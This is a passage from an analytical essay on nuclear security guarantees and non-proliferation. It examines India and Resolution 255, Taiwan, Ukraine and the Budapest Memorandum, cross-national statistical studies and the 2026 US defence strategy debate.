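The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made identical declarations in the UN Security Council on 17 June 1968. Two days later the Council welcomed them in a short resolution, *Resolution 255 (1968)*, which can be compared with the list of requirements that Jha had given the State Department.

| What India asked for in 1967 | What Resolution 255 provides |
|---|---|
| Cover against nuclear blackmail as well as attack | Covers both |
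| A pledge from at least the United States and the Soviet Union | The Council "welcomes the intention" of "certain States" to help |
| Action as soon as a threat begins to develop | Nuclear-armed permanent members "would have to act immediately", in ways the text does not specify |
| Help under the right of self-defence first, with the Security Council informed afterwards | Reaffirms the right of self-defence, but nobody promises to use it on another state's behalf |
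| Protection whatever the merits of the dispute | Nothing on this |
| Protection for non-nuclear states generally | Assistance only for parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The wording that Jha had called weak stayed almost unchanged. Because help was to come "in accordance with the Charter", any permanent member could veto Council action, even if it was the attacker. In 1968 the government on Taiwan still held China's seat, so Beijing could not veto action against a Chinese attack until it took the seat in 1971.

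Gandhi had already told the Canadian high commissioner that the proposed assurances were not credible, according to the US Embassy in New Delhi's *NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (1968). A committee of senior Indian officials wanted to vote against the paragraph about assistance, but a comment published with Husain's *NPT and Security Assurances* (1968) recommended abstaining. India abstained, along with Pakistan, Algeria, Brazil and France, and the resolution passed by ten votes to none.

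### Would a guarantee have kept India non-nuclear?

India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has never joined it. In *The Making of a ‘Ship-to-Mouth’ Nuclear Power*, Sarkar (2014) argues that the Johnson administration made non-proliferation a priority but would not take the steps that might have stopped India. Sarkar's *The Making of a Non-Aligned Nuclear Power* finds that India did not sign because it felt insecure in its region and had poor relations with Washington.

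India might well have accepted a firm guarantee as an alternative to the bomb, because its government had doubts about building one. Shastri preferred guarantees, and his successors were in no hurry to build a bomb. *Waiting for the Bomb* (Joshi 2017) shows that the foreign ministry's leaders rejected a November 1964 paper that favoured nuclear weapons, and that the Department of Atomic Energy was still arguing against a strategic force in April 1970. Homi Sethna, a leading nuclear official, thought a small programme was worse than none because it might provoke China to strike first, and that a credible deterrent would need 150 bombs. A memo quoted by Frontline estimated that making just twenty a year would raise annual running costs to $100 million, excluding delivery systems.

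But many of India's objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had nothing to do with protection, so an American promise to fight China would not have answered them. Jha told McNamara that it was "a rough treaty" because it made only non-nuclear states open their civil plants to inspectors. India also wanted the right to explode nuclear devices for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. The Americans proposed to sell that service, and according to IDSA's *NPT@50*, Indian officials called the idea "atomic apartheid". Vikram Sarabhai, who had succeeded Bhabha, said that India was reluctant to give up the option of a bomb unless disarmament followed.

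In August 1971, with war against Pakistan approaching, India signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that came close to giving it a guarantor. The two agreed to consult immediately and take "effective measures" if either faced an attack. India tested a nuclear device less than three years later, but it described the test as peaceful and did not build a usable arsenal until the late 1980s, so the Soviet tie may have encouraged delay. The political scientist Andrew Kennedy has made a similar argument, emphasizing the informal protection India had first from Washington and then from Moscow.

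This informal protection gave neither superpower much leverage. If both would come to India's aid against China in any case, as Jha believed, India lost little by refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Washington could threaten to take something valuable away from South Korea, but it had promised India so little that it had almost nothing to withdraw. A real guarantee would probably have postponed the 1974 test. It is less clear that it would have persuaded India to sign the treaty, which Indian governments opposed on principle and could not easily have justified at home.

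### Taiwan after its treaty

Taiwan's government, which had lost the Chinese civil war in 1949, gained the kind of promise that India lacked when it signed a mutual defence treaty with the United States in December 1954. The United States later stationed nuclear weapons on the island and kept them there until 1974. Van Hooft nonetheless lists Taiwan among the states that considered or began their own nuclear weapons programmes.

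The work began after China's 1964 test, while the treaty was in force. In 1967 the defence ministry proposed spending about $140 million on a heavy-water reactor and plants for producing heavy water and separating plutonium. The government did not buy the whole package, but it bought a research reactor from Canada of the type that made the plutonium for India's test, and its scientists built a small reprocessing laboratory.

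By 1976 American officials suspected that Taiwan was reprocessing fuel. That September Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised them that Taiwan would not do so, but the Americans did not think he had kept his word, and in 1977 they made Taiwan dismantle its reprocessing laboratory. During the same period, the United States was also campaigning against South Korea's nuclear programme.

In December 1978 President Carter announced that the United States would recognise the Communist government in Beijing, and gave the required year's notice to end the US defence treaty with Taiwan. The treaty ended on 1 January 1980. Taiwan resumed secret weapons work in the 1980s, aiming to be able to build a bomb within months of being ordered to. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior figure at its nuclear research institute, was reporting to the CIA. The agency brought him to the United States in January 1988, the month President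 Chiang Ching-kuo died. American officials then pressed the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to close the reactor and dismantle a new plutonium facility, and he agreed.

Taiwan resumed its nuclear programme after the treaty ended in 1980, as we would expect if the treaty had been compensation for restraint. But this does not explain why Taiwan started the programme when it had both the treaty and American nuclear weapons on its soil. It is even harder to explain why American pressure still worked in 1988, when Washington no longer had an alliance it could threaten to end.

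Part of the answer is that Taiwan had become more dependent on the United States in other ways. Nuclear reactors running on American-controlled fuel generated about half of its electricity in the mid-1980s, and it had few other suppliers of advanced weapons. Congress had also softened the loss of the treaty by passing the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which provides for the sale of defensive arms and calls any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by force a matter of "grave concern" to the United States. The act does not oblige the United States to fight, but Beijing cannot be sure that it won't, and a moderate chance of American intervention may be enough to deter an attacker with a lot to lose.

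China has long indicated that it might attack if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons. Taiwan therefore faces a greater danger of preventive attack than West Germany did, since West Germany had American divisions defending it. There is no public evidence that Taiwan has worked on nuclear weapons since 1988. Taiwan closed its last power reactor in May 2025, so the United States can no longer put pressure on it by threatening its supply of reactor fuel, but Taiwan still relies on American arms.

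### The warheads in Ukraine

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Ukraine had nuclear weapons on its territory but no guarantor. The arsenal included about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles, around 40 heavy bombers and several thousand short-range weapons, and was larger than those of Britain, France and China combined. All the short-range weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992.

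Control of the rest was divided. Ukraine paid the troops who guarded the missiles and had many of them swear an oath to it. An agreement among the former Soviet republics required the Russian president to obtain Ukraine's consent before using the weapons. But the codes and the command system were in Moscow, so Ukraine could object to a launch but not order one.

In *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), the fullest study of these events, the historian Mariana Budjeryn argues against two popular accounts. She holds that Ukraine did not foolishly give away a working deterrent, because it could not fire the missiles, but that the warheads were not useless to it either. Ukraine had built many of the missiles at a factory in Dnipropetrovsk, and a design bureau in Kharkiv had made guidance systems for them. Budjeryn thinks Ukraine's engineers could probably have taken control of some of the force with time.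 The bombers' cruise missiles were perhaps the most likely candidates, since the intercontinental missiles were designed to reach America and were poorly suited to nearby Russian targets.

Maintaining an arsenal would have been much harder than seizing one. Ukraine had no plant for making or refurbishing warheads, and the ones it held would have needed replacing within years. Its economy was collapsing, with prices rising about a hundredfold in 1993 alone. Russia might have used force at the first sign that Ukrainians were tampering with the warheads' locks, and the United States and Europe would have withheld money and recognition that the new state badly needed. Budjeryn stresses this last point. Ukrainian leaders wanted to join Europe, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no category for a state that had inherited nuclear weapons, so keeping them would have made Ukraine an outcast.

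The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued the opposite at the time. In a 1993 article for *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that Ukraine could not defend itself against Russia by conventional means, that no state would give it a meaningful security guarantee, and that a nuclear deterrent was the only reliable alternative. He was right about the guarantee, and the invasion of 2022 has made the danger he described hard to dismiss. His case is weak where it assumes that Ukraine would survive the interval between claiming the weapons and being able to use them. An operational Ukrainian force might have deterred Russia in 2014, but it is much less certain that Ukraine could have acquired one and kept it until then.

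### The Budapest Memorandum, clause by clause

In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would give Ukraine reactor fuel equal in value to the warheads' uranium, and the United States would help pay for the disarmament. Carl Robichaud writes in the magazine Asterisk that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan "traded away" their Soviet weapons for economic and security assistance.

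The security part came in Budapest on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine formally joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States, Russia and Britain signed a memorandum with six substantive clauses:

1. They will respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
2. They will not threaten or use force against its territory or political independence, and will never use their weapons against it except in self-defence or otherwise as the UN Charter allows.
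3. They will not use economic coercion to make Ukraine subordinate its sovereign rights to their interests.
4. They will seek immediate Security Council action to help Ukraine if it suffers aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used".
5. They will not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacks them or their allies in association with a nuclear-armed state.
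6. They will consult one another if a question arises about these commitments.

Hardly any of this was new. The first three clauses restated earlier promises, mostly from the UN Charter and the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security. The fourth repeated the idea behind Resolution 255 and had the same flaw, since Russia could veto the Security Council action it promised to seek. None of the six clauses required a signatory to defend Ukraine.

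Ukraine had asked for more, but American negotiators insisted on "assurances" because a "guarantee" would have implied a military commitment like the one to NATO members. The Clinton administration was unwilling to promise to fight Russia over Ukraine, and did not think it could get the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty required. Rusk had given India much the same reason in 1967. Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both "assurance" and "guarantee", so American diplomats stated on the record that they meant "assurance" in the English sense. The Ukrainian government understood this when it signed, but Ukrainians who later read about "guarantees" often did not.

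Ukraine could have held out for longer, but its position was weakening as the warheads aged and its economy shrank. The last warheads left for Russia in June 1996.

### From Crimea to the talks of 2026

Russia seized Crimea in early 2014, which broke the first two clauses. Ukraine called for consultations under the sixth. The American and British foreign ministers met their Ukrainian counterpart in Paris that March, but the Russian minister, Sergei Lavrov, would not join them. Moscow first claimed that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state to which it had no obligations. Lavrov later argued that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, though the text of the second clause plainly contradicts this.

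President Volodymyr Zelensky asked for consultations again on 19 February 2022, and Russia launched its full invasion five days later. The memorandum did not oblige Britain and the United States to fight. They met its requirements and went further, imposing sanctions on Russia and sending Ukraine large quantities of weapons. But this help depended on who was in office. The Trump administration ended American aid in 2025, as van Hooft notes, although European governments could still buy American weapons for Ukraine.

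The memorandum failed completely as a deterrent. It gave Russia no reason to expect a military response, so it did not change Moscow's estimate of p in the deterrence inequality. It worked better as a means of disarmament, and in that respect Washington got what it wanted. Many Ukrainians regard the deal as a swindle. It may be fairer to say that a weak state gave up weapons it could not keep in return for the best terms it was offered, and that Russia, which had signed the memorandum, later seized some of its territory.

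Ukraine now asks for binding guarantees. In October 2024 Zelensky said that his country needed either nuclear weapons or an alliance such as NATO, then added that it had chosen NATO. With membership blocked, negotiators turned to substitutes. In Paris in January 2026, Britain and France signed a declaration of intent to send troops to Ukraine after a ceasefire. Zelensky said that month that a separate American guarantee was ready to sign and would then go to Congress and the Ukrainian parliament. He had earlier said that the United States was offering a 15-year guarantee and that he wanted one of up to 50 years.

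Congressional approval would be a real change from the Budapest Memorandum, which no legislature ratified as a treaty. Foreign soldiers in Ukraine would be another, because their presence would make it harder for their governments to stay out of a new war. But the European force was to arrive only after the fighting stopped, and Russia has repeatedly rejected Western troops in Ukraine, so the plan gives Moscow a reason to avoid a ceasefire.

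### Pledges for everyone else

Ukraine had something to trade, unlike many other states without a guarantor. Asterisk counts 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and well over a hundred of them have no nuclear-armed guarantor and were never offered one. Most had no means of building a bomb, and many had no nuclear-armed enemy. Others, such as Sweden, had seriously considered nuclear weapons and gave up the idea while outside any alliance.

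These states instead have negative security assurances, which are promises by nuclear powers not to attack them with nuclear weapons. A promise to help the victim of a nuclear attack, as in Resolution 255, is a positive assurance. The five recognised nuclear powers have all given negative assurances on different terms, and China's is the simplest. *Security Assurances* includes China's 1978 pledge that "at no time and in no circumstances" would it use nuclear weapons first, and its 1982 call for every nuclear state to promise unconditionally not to use them against non-nuclear countries.

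The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also made pledges in 1978, but with exceptions. The American pledge covered members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless they attacked the United States or its allies together with a nuclear-armed state. Washington wanted to keep the option of a nuclear response to a Warsaw Pact invasion, in which Polish and Czechoslovak troops would have fought beside the Soviets. This exception reassured West Germany but reduced the protection offered to other countries. Any state that might fight alongside a nuclear power could not be sure it was covered.

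In April 1995, a few weeks before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members extended it indefinitely, all five nuclear powers issued new or repeated pledges, which the Security Council took note of in Resolution 984. Governments that had waited since 1968 for something stronger were not much impressed, because the pledges were political statements that a later government could reinterpret or withdraw. Non-aligned states wanted a treaty, but the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva has had the subject on its agenda since 1979 without producing one.

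Some states have legal protection through nuclear-weapon-free zones. Members ban nuclear weapons from their region and ask the five recognized nuclear powers to sign a protocol promising not to attack them with such weapons. The first zone, created in 1967, now covers all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean, and all five powers have ratified its protocol. Protection is less complete elsewhere. The United States has signed the protocols for Africa, the South Pacific and Central Asia, but the Senate has not approved them.

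Even a binding pledge of this sort would cover only nuclear attack. Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970, and the United States and Israel went to war with it in 2026 using conventional weapons, which no negative assurance forbids. Ukraine's losses have also come from conventional weapons. A NATO member attacked this way could invoke a promise of defence, while a non-aligned state would have the UN Charter and whatever help it could persuade others to send.

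## Evidence across many states on restraint and credibility

The effect of a guarantee is hard to separate, in a single country, from the effects of the threats, domestic politics and fear of attack that came with it. Political scientists have tried to get around this by comparing many countries. For each country and year, they record whether the country had a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state and whether it was exploring, pursuing or acquiring nuclear weapons. They then estimate how much a pact changed the likelihood that a country would do any of these, after allowing for wealth, rivals and other influences.

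### Did guarantees cause restraint?

Singh and Way (2004) used data on 154 countries from 1945 to 2000, and Jo and Gartzke (2007) covered 1939 to 1992. Both studies counted a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state as a nuclear guarantee. Both found that states with such a pact were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but neither found a statistically significant effect on whether states pursued them. Neil Narang reviews these results in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (2014).

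Later studies disagreed with these and with each other. Bleek and Lorber (2014), who focused on guarantees, found that protected states were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann (2009) and Müller and Schmidt (2010) found that protected states were more likely to start a programme or acquire a weapon. Reiter (2014) distinguished between kinds of commitment and found the clearest link with restraint where the guarantor had stationed nuclear weapons in the country. South Korea and Taiwan do not fit that finding well, since both began weapons programmes while American nuclear weapons were stationed there.

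If Singh and Way's pattern is right, it fits an explanation based on leverage better than one based on compensation, because the effect is on whether states finish a nuclear weapons programme rather than on whether they start one.

These studies often estimate the factor by which a pact multiplies the yearly risk, which is easier to judge as a change in probability. Take an invented state with a 1 per cent chance each year of acquiring nuclear weapons. Over 30 years its chance of doing so is

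1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26 per cent

If a guarantee halves the yearly risk that a state builds a bomb, the risk over 30 years falls from 26 to 14 per cent. Among a hundred such states, the guarantee would keep 12 from building one, 74 would have gone without one anyway, and 14 would build one despite the guarantee. So even when a guarantee works well, crediting it with the restraint of all 86 states that go without a bomb greatly overstates its effect.

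The real estimates are also very uncertain. Narang writes that guarantees are generally associated with less proliferation, but that the margins of error are usually too wide to rule out no effect. Suppose the data in the example were consistent with anything from an 80 per cent cut in the yearly risk to a 30 per cent increase. The 30-year chance under a guarantee could then be between 6 and 32 per cent, compared with 26 per cent without one.

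This uncertainty arises mainly because only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, counting South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. The United States was the first, so it could not have had a nuclear-armed protector. Of the other nine, Britain, France and China had a pact with a nuclear power when they first tested, and so did North Korea if one counts its 1961 treaty with China. Reclassifying one or two of these countries can change the result. Adding more years of data helps less than it seems to, because another decade in which Belgium builds no nuclear weapons adds ten rows but no new decision.

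Researchers also disagree about which states were protected. Sukin, in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, points out that a widely used list of defence pacts omits the American treaty with South Korea because the Korean War never formally ended. This makes guarantees look more effective than they were, since South Korea was a protected ally that sought the bomb. Some studies also count American pacts with Latin American states from 1945, which included no nuclear promise. This makes guarantees look less effective, because Argentina and Brazil, which both later ran secret nuclear programmes, are then counted as protected states. Narang wrongly lists South Korea and Taiwan among the allies that did not pursue nuclear weapons.

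### Who gets a guarantee

More careful lists would not solve the selection problem. Guarantors often protect states in danger, and sometimes states they suspect of wanting a bomb, and both kinds were already more likely than others to start a nuclear programme.

Suppose there are 20 threatened states, each with a 40 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme, and 80 safe ones, each with a 2 per cent chance. A guarantor protects 15 of the threatened states and 10 of the safe ones, which halves their risk. On average, about 3 of the 25 protected states start a programme, or 12 per cent. Among the 75 unprotected states, between 3 and 4 do, or about 5 per cent. Someone who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that guarantees more than double the risk.

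Statisticians can correct for this if they can measure the threat and the temptation. Counting past disputes with a neighbour gives some idea of the threat. It is much harder to measure what Adenauer or Sato privately wanted, and the guarantor's intelligence services may have known more about it than any data set shows.

Selection effects can also make guarantees look more effective than they are. Iceland and Luxembourg have been under the American umbrella since 1949 and have never built a bomb, but the umbrella is probably not the reason.

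Narang instead compared stronger and weaker guarantees. Using defence pacts from 1950 to 2001, he found that non-nuclear allies spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons when their treaties were more precise and had more military institutions behind them. This fits West Germany, which wanted a seat in NATO's nuclear planning as well as a treaty. But a guarantor is also more willing to build joint institutions with an ally it already trusts, so this comparison has a selection problem too.

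The political scientist Etel Solingen doubts that alliances explain much about why states forgo nuclear weapons. She lists the shah's Iran, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and Iraq among the states that superpower defence ties did not persuade to abstain, though some of those ties were much looser than NATO's. In her view, a guarantee works only if it suits the government's domestic goals. Willy Brandt's signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this view well, since his conservative predecessor had the same guarantee and would not sign.

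### Why the guarantor's other tools matter

Historical case studies can follow the order of events, which statistics often miss. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka compares West Germany, Japan and South Korea in detail and adds shorter studies of Britain, France, Norway, Australia and Taiwan. He concludes that alliances are less useful against proliferation than most people assume, and that a guarantor can more easily keep an ally from starting a nuclear programme than stop one that has begun. Where the United States did stop a programme, he gives more credit to the ally's dependence on American money and technology than to threats against the alliance.

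This can be reconciled with Singh and Way's finding that pacts reduced acquisition but not pursuit. If programmes are so hard to stop, protected allies that start one should usually finish, but something other than the pact may have stopped them. American allies tended to buy American reactors, fuel and weapons, so researchers using a data set that records only the treaty may credit it with what a supplier did. South Korea is a clear example, because Park gave up his reprocessing plant in response to a threat concerning a reactor loan.

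The historian Francis Gavin argues more broadly in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a central aim of American strategy after 1945, alongside containing the Soviet Union and keeping the world economy open. Washington combined alliances and arms sales with export controls, sanctions and threats to abandon allies, and it coerced friends as well as enemies.

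If Gavin is right, the effect of protection alone is hard to estimate, because the United States rarely offered it alone. Gerzhoy's work on West Germany and the argument that the superpowers colluded both support this view. The evidence suggests that guarantees probably reduced proliferation, but that much of the effect came from the threats and supply of technology that accompanied them.

### Did guarantees deter attack?

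The evidence on attackers is somewhat more consistent. In *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) identified 23 foreign nuclear deployments between 1945 and 2000 and asked whether the host countries suffered fewer attacks than others. They found that pacts with nuclear states deter attackers, and do so far better than ordinary alliances, but that nuclear weapons on allied soil add nothing. They conclude that an American nuclear force based offshore would protect allies just as well as bombs on their soil.

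Selection probably affects both halves of this result. The superpowers sent many of their weapons to places where they thought war was likely, such as West Germany, so the hosts may look no safer than average even if the weapons reduced their risk. Pacts may look more effective than they are because the riskiest cases are left out. Guarantors are reluctant to promise to fight for a state they expect to have to defend, and Washington refused such a promise to India in 1967 and to Ukraine in 1994.

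Learning from one ally's safety is even harder. Suppose that a country has a 10 per cent chance of being attacked in any decade without a guarantee, and a 5 per cent chance with one. The chance of seventy years without an attack would then be 48 per cent without the guarantee and 70 per cent with it. The long peace is therefore only weak evidence that the guarantee worked, favouring that conclusion by a ratio of about three to two.

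Peace in Western Europe is weaker evidence that extended deterrence works than the number of countries suggests. If Moscow never wanted to invade, that alone would explain why every NATO member was safe, so the members do not count as separate successes. A failed guarantee, by contrast, is obvious to everyone. Allies therefore have to judge a guarantee mostly by what the guarantor says and does in peacetime.

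### Do allies believe the promise?

Narang treats low defence spending as a sign that an ally feels protected, but a government may also spend little because it thinks nobody will attack. Sukin instead asked people directly, in an online survey experiment with 1,233 participants in the United Kingdom in April and May 2021. Participants imagined that Russia had invaded a NATO member.

She randomly varied three details of the scenario: whether Russia had used nuclear or conventional weapons, whether British military officials thought an American response was very likely or very unlikely, and whether that response would be nuclear or conventional. Respondents then said whether they approved of further British investment in nuclear weapons.

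Sukin expected people to want more British nuclear weapons after hearing that the Americans would probably use theirs. If guarantees replace an ally's own weapons, those people should have wanted fewer. She argues that an ally can fear its guarantor will be too willing to use nuclear weapons on its behalf, because the fighting would take place in or near the ally's territory. This differs from the fear of entrapment because the quarrel is the ally's own. She finds a precedent in the 1950s, when some British ministers wanted a hydrogen bomb partly to gain influence over a US government they considered rash and impatient.

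| What respondents heard | Approved of more investment in British nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| An American nuclear response was likely | 36 per cent |
| An American nuclear response was unlikely | 33 per cent |
| An American conventional response was likely | 30 per cent |

The differences are in the direction her theory predicts, but they are small. Her main models use 985 respondents, about 250 in each group. With groups that size, chance would produce a gap of three points or more about half the time, and a gap of six points or more about one time in six. The statistical term her argument depends on is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only when she controls for respondents' views on foreign policy.

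The experiment gives weak evidence that believable guarantees backfire and no sign that they reduce the wish for national weapons, although it could have missed a modest reduction. Sukin's similar result in South Korea is more relevant to restraint, because Britain already had an arsenal, and supporting spending on it is a much smaller step than starting a weapons programme.

Her other findings cast doubt on Denis Healey's claim that Europeans need 95 per cent credibility to feel reassured. Among her respondents, 41 per cent did not want NATO to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances, even if Russia had used them against a NATO member. About half trusted the United States with nuclear weapons only a little or not at all, and 58 per cent expected it to use them someday. These people may not have wanted a nearly certain nuclear response. They wanted the threat to prevent a war, and a lower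 chance of retaliation might be enough for that.

### The 2026 National Defense Strategy

Allies also have to judge whether the United States still intends to protect them with its nuclear weapons. The Department of War published its *2026 National Defense Strategy* on 23 January 2026, and commentators differ on what it means for extended deterrence.

The new US National Defense Strategy never mentions extended deterrence, according to *Parsing the New National Defense Strategy* (2026) by David Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official in Trump's first term (not the historian who wrote about West Germany). He adds that every administration since the Second World War had endorsed the policy. The Pentagon promises a "robust and modern nuclear deterrent capable of addressing the strategic threats to our country", but the extracts in *Fleshing Out the America First Framework as Peace Through Strength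 Projections* (2026) show that this promise appears in the part on defending the American homeland. The corresponding summary on allies offers them "critical but more limited support" in Europe and other theatres, and does not mention nuclear weapons.

But the Pentagon has not withdrawn the nuclear umbrella either. Rühle writes that the administration has explicitly said extended deterrence will continue, and cites a speech that Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, gave to NATO defence ministers on 12 February. The published strategy is only a summary of a classified one, as KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* explains, so the full version may be more explicit. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) reports that the analyst Mark Schneider finds a "traditional concept of nuclear deterrence" even in the public text.

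The accounts differ mainly because some describe the document and others describe the policy. The policy still exists, but the document omits it, and the administration does not plan a separate Nuclear Posture Review that might put it back in writing. The 2022 review stated that the nuclear umbrella let allies stay safe without their own weapons, but in 2026 allies have to rely on a speech, which a government can contradict with fewer consequences.

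The Pentagon's ranking of threats may matter more than the missing term. The Pentagon writes that allies should lead against dangers that are "less severe for us but more so for them", and that Russia "is in no position to make a bid for European hegemony". Both claims are plausible, but Moscow can infer from them that Washington sees less at stake in Europe than it did in the Cold War, and an attacker's estimate of p depends on what it thinks the guarantor has at stake. Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026) quotes a similar line about South Korea, which the Pentagon considers "capable of taking primary responsibility for deterring North Korea".

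The strategy also changes what the United States asks for in return. The Pentagon wants every ally to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and related security. According to Trachtenberg, the strategy does not mention nuclear proliferation. An expert cited in a European Parliament briefing, EPRS (2026), warns against relying on allied spending without specifying what happens to allies that fall short. During the Cold War, Washington also wanted allies to pay more, but it told them plainly that it cared whether they built nuclear weapons.

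### Is the umbrella broken?

Lind and Press go further than the Pentagon. In their summer 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, they argue that it no longer makes sense for the United States to fight a major nuclear war for distant allies caught up in regional conflicts, because it would gain little compared with what it could lose. On this view, a friendlier president would not restore the guarantee. They call extended deterrence a bluff and want allies to have nuclear weapons that do not depend on an American decision.

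One proposal for Europe would let France and Britain release some of their air-delivered nuclear weapons to other allies in a crisis. The leader of the United States, Britain or France could then authorise NATO to use nuclear weapons. This would raise p, the probability of a nuclear response, if the three governments judged the situation differently, since an attacker would have to be confident that all of them would hold back. But Britain retired its last air-delivered nuclear bomb in 1998, so most of the weapons would have to come from France, which has refused to share the decision to use them.

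Rühle, a former NATO official, replies that Lind and Press are asking the wrong question. In his view, Washington promised only not to rule out a nuclear response. It never promised to sacrifice New York for Seoul, and no president would agree to that in advance. He also doubts that France would launch a nuclear weapon in NATO's name if Washington and London objected. He points out that Lind and Press want to send American nuclear weapons and troops forward while South Korea builds its own arsenal, so their plan would strengthen the guarantee they consider a bluff in order to replace it safely.

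His reply works for the attacker, since even a small chance of catastrophe may deter it. It is less reassuring to an ally, because he concedes that the answer to the ally's question is no. He is also too confident when he credits American extended deterrence for the nuclear abstinence of wealthy states. Sweden and Switzerland gave up nuclear weapons without a guarantee, and the statistics cannot support so strong a claim even for states that had one. He may still be right that withdrawing the guarantees could set off the largest wave of proliferation yet, since some allies that would have stayed non-nuclear in calmer times might not do so now.

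Dalton (2026), in *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, argued against allied arsenals in March, before Lind and Press's article appeared. Dalton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, focuses on what would happen after an ally decided to build. He argues that if Japan had nuclear weapons and fought China over disputed islands, China would still plan to strike the American forces based in Japan. The United States would therefore face much the same danger with less control over events. He also recalls that in 2024 South Korea's president Yoon sent drones over Pyongyang, hoping for a military response that would justify martial law, and says such a leader would be more dangerous with nuclear weapons.

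An ally that built its own nuclear weapons would also take risks. Dalton thinks it might remain vulnerable to preventive action until it had a survivable arsenal of perhaps a hundred weapons. China could also hurt it through economic retaliation, as it has already hurt South Korea and Japan over much smaller disputes. The ally would still need strong conventional forces, because nuclear threats do little against limited attacks. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in January 2026 that Europeans who wanted to defend themselves alone would have to spend 10 per cent of national income on defence, double the present target.

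Dalton also doubts that Washington could choose which countries got nuclear weapons. If it accepted a German arsenal, Poland might want one too, and Japan and South Korea might react to each other in the same way. A friendly country may also turn hostile while it still has the weapons. The United States overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1980s because it needed help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and Pakistani technology later reached North Korea, Iran and Libya.

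This is a strong argument that new arsenals would not make anyone safe quickly. But the comparison assumes that the alliance still works reasonably well, which Lind and Press deny. If p has fallen close to zero, an ally that stays non-nuclear has little protection left to lose. Nobody can measure p, so listing the dangers of proliferation cannot settle the disagreement. For most allies, the sensible test is whether American protection is still worth more than the years of exposure that a weapons programme would bring. It probably is, because troops are still in place and no arsenal is ready.

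Washington used to stop allies from seeking nuclear weapons by threatening to withdraw its protection. Dalton admits that this threat has weakened, and he thinks allies already expect to lose some protection and have taken this into account. He wants both sides to state openly how American guarantees, economic cooperation and allied restraint depend on each other. That would make the exchange more explicit than it ever was with West Germany or Japan.

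### Five conditions for restraint

The cases and the statistics suggest five conditions that might make a guarantee secure restraint:

- It replaces what the ally gives up.
- The guarantor has a visible stake in the ally.
- The guarantor can detect cheating.
- It can punish cheating.
- The ally keeps some recourse if the guarantor abandons it.

| Case | Replaces what is forgone | Visible stake | Detection | Punishment | Recourse | Outcome |
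|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Stayed non-nuclear |
| Japan | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stayed non-nuclear |
| South Korea, 1970s | Doubtful after 1971 | Shrinking | Yes | Yes | Little | Started, then stopped |
| Taiwan, 1980s | No | Weak | Yes | Yes | Little | Started, then stopped |
| Ukraine, 1990s | No | No | Yes | Yes | None | Gave up its warheads |
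| India, to 1974 | No | No | Partly | No | Gave up nothing | Tested a device |
| France | No | Yes | Yes | No | Gave up nothing | Built an arsenal |
| China | No | Weak | Yes | No | Gave up nothing | Built an arsenal |

The entries are judgements, and knowing the outcomes could have biased them. Of the conditions, punishment matches the outcomes most clearly. The state ended up without nuclear weapons in all five cases where a guarantor or major power could punish it severely, and built or tested one in the three cases where none could. This pattern agrees with Lanoszka's emphasis on economic and technological dependence, though eight cases are too few to prove a rule.

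Outside powers can punish a state that is not their ally. Taiwan had lost its defense treaty by 1988 and Ukraine never had one, but both depended on outsiders for things they could not easily replace. An alliance also doesn't guarantee that punishment is possible. Washington was allied with France, but could neither credibly withdraw its protection nor withhold technology that France badly needed.

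Compensating an ally for what it gives up appears to affect its desire for a bomb more than whether it gets one. Japan mainly wanted security, which protection could supply. France wanted freedom to act outside NATO, China wanted to be a great power, and India objected to unequal rules, so a better military promise would have left much of their motive intact. West Germany also wanted equal standing and never fully got it. It stayed non-nuclear but argued with Washington for years, which suggests that partial compensation can keep an ally non-nuclear, but with more political conflict.

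Visible American commitments did most to restrain allies when they consisted of soldiers, as South Korea's different reactions to the withdrawal of troops in 1971 and nuclear weapons in 1991 suggest. Yet France built a bomb even though American troops were stationed nearby and, until the 1960s, on its own soil. A visible commitment makes abandonment less likely, but it doesn't address an ally's other reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

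Detection is necessary for punishment, but alone it does little to stop a weapons programme. Detection was relatively easy in the 1970s, because an ally usually had to buy a reactor or a reprocessing plant abroad, and suppliers could tell Washington what it had ordered. Taiwan's later programme was harder to follow, and the CIA relied on an informer inside it. Moscow knew a great deal about China's programme because it had helped build it, but still could not stop it.

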